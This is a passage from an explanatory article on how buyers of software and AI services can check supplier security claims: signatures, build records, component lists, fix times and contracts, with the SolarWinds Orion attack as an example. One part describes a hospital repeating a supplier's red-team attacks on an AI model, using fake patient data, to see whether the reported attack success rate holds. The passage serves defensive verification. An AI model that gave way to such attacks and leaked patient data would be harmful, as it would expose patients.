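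"Appropriate" is vague, and European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the parts of the law that the standard covers. In late 2025 the cybersecurity standard was still a draft, and the European Commission cited delays to the standards when it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Even then, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so buyers will often receive another self-declaration, though it will have legal force.

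### Evidence a buyer can check

A buyer doesn't have to wait for these audits. Some evidence is available now, and a supplier can't easily fake all of it.

| Evidence | What the buyer does | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Confirms that the files are the ones the supplier signed | Whether they were already harmful |
| Build record | Compares the files with the recorded source and build steps | Whether the system that made the record was honest |
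| List of components | Looks up known flaws in each version | Flaws nobody has reported |
| Attack results with their method | Repeats some of the attacks | How well the product resists new attacks |
| Fix times | Compares researchers' reports with dates of updates | Flaws the supplier found and kept quiet about |

Software can carry a valid signature even though it has been tampered with, as happened in the Orion attack. The hackers' program on SolarWinds' build server swapped in a malicious source file while Orion was compiling. SolarWinds then signed the result as its own product, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong.

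A build record is a signed file that identifies the source code, the build steps and the hash of the finished product. A program from an unofficial build would have no matching record. But hackers who control the build server, as in the Orion case, may be able to produce a false record. The best defence is for a second party to build the same source on a separate machine and compare the hashes. This works for ordinary software if the build gives the same result every time and the second party has access to the source.

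Repeating a training run to check that it produces the same weights rarely works for large models, because training costs too much and small differences in the order of calculations usually lead to different weights. A supplier can still record the hashes of the training data and the resulting weights, and have the record signed by a system that its training engineers can't alter. A buyer could then at least establish that the model it received came from the recorded run.

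The list of components is more limited but easy to use. If the mail company's list includes PyTorch 2.9, the hospital can look up that version and find the loading flaw that PyTorch fixed in 2.10.0. For a cloud service, Vought recommends that agencies ask for a list of the components in the running system, which may differ from those in the installation package.

The hospital never receives the assistant's files, so it can't check a signature, but it can test the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the mail company reports that 5 of 1,000 attacks succeeded and shares the prompts, the scorer and the version it tested. With the company's permission, the hospital sends 300 of the prompts, chosen at random, to a test account with fake patient data. It should see one or two successes. If it sees nine, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the mail company has to explain what changed. Perhaps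 it ran the original test with a stronger content filter or on another version of the model. Without the prompts and the scorer, the hospital couldn't tell whether its results differed because the report was false or because it had chosen different attacks.

Outsiders can partly see how long suppliers take to fix flaws. Microsoft, for example, took about five months to fix the Copilot flaw. A buyer should ask how a supplier calculates its fix times, because an average may leave out flaws that are still open. Suppose a supplier fixed eight serious flaws in an average of 20 days, while two others have been open for 200 days each. It can truthfully report an average of 20 days, but if the two open flaws are included, the average is already 56 days and still rising.

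The hospital can also write some of this into its contract. It could require the mail company to repeat the agreed attacks after every model change, send the results within a week, and fix any leak of patient data by a set date. The contract should also include the federal form's promise to give notice when a practice stops. According to the SEC, SolarWinds staff knew within weeks that parts of the Security Statement were untrue, but customers could still read it on the website years later.
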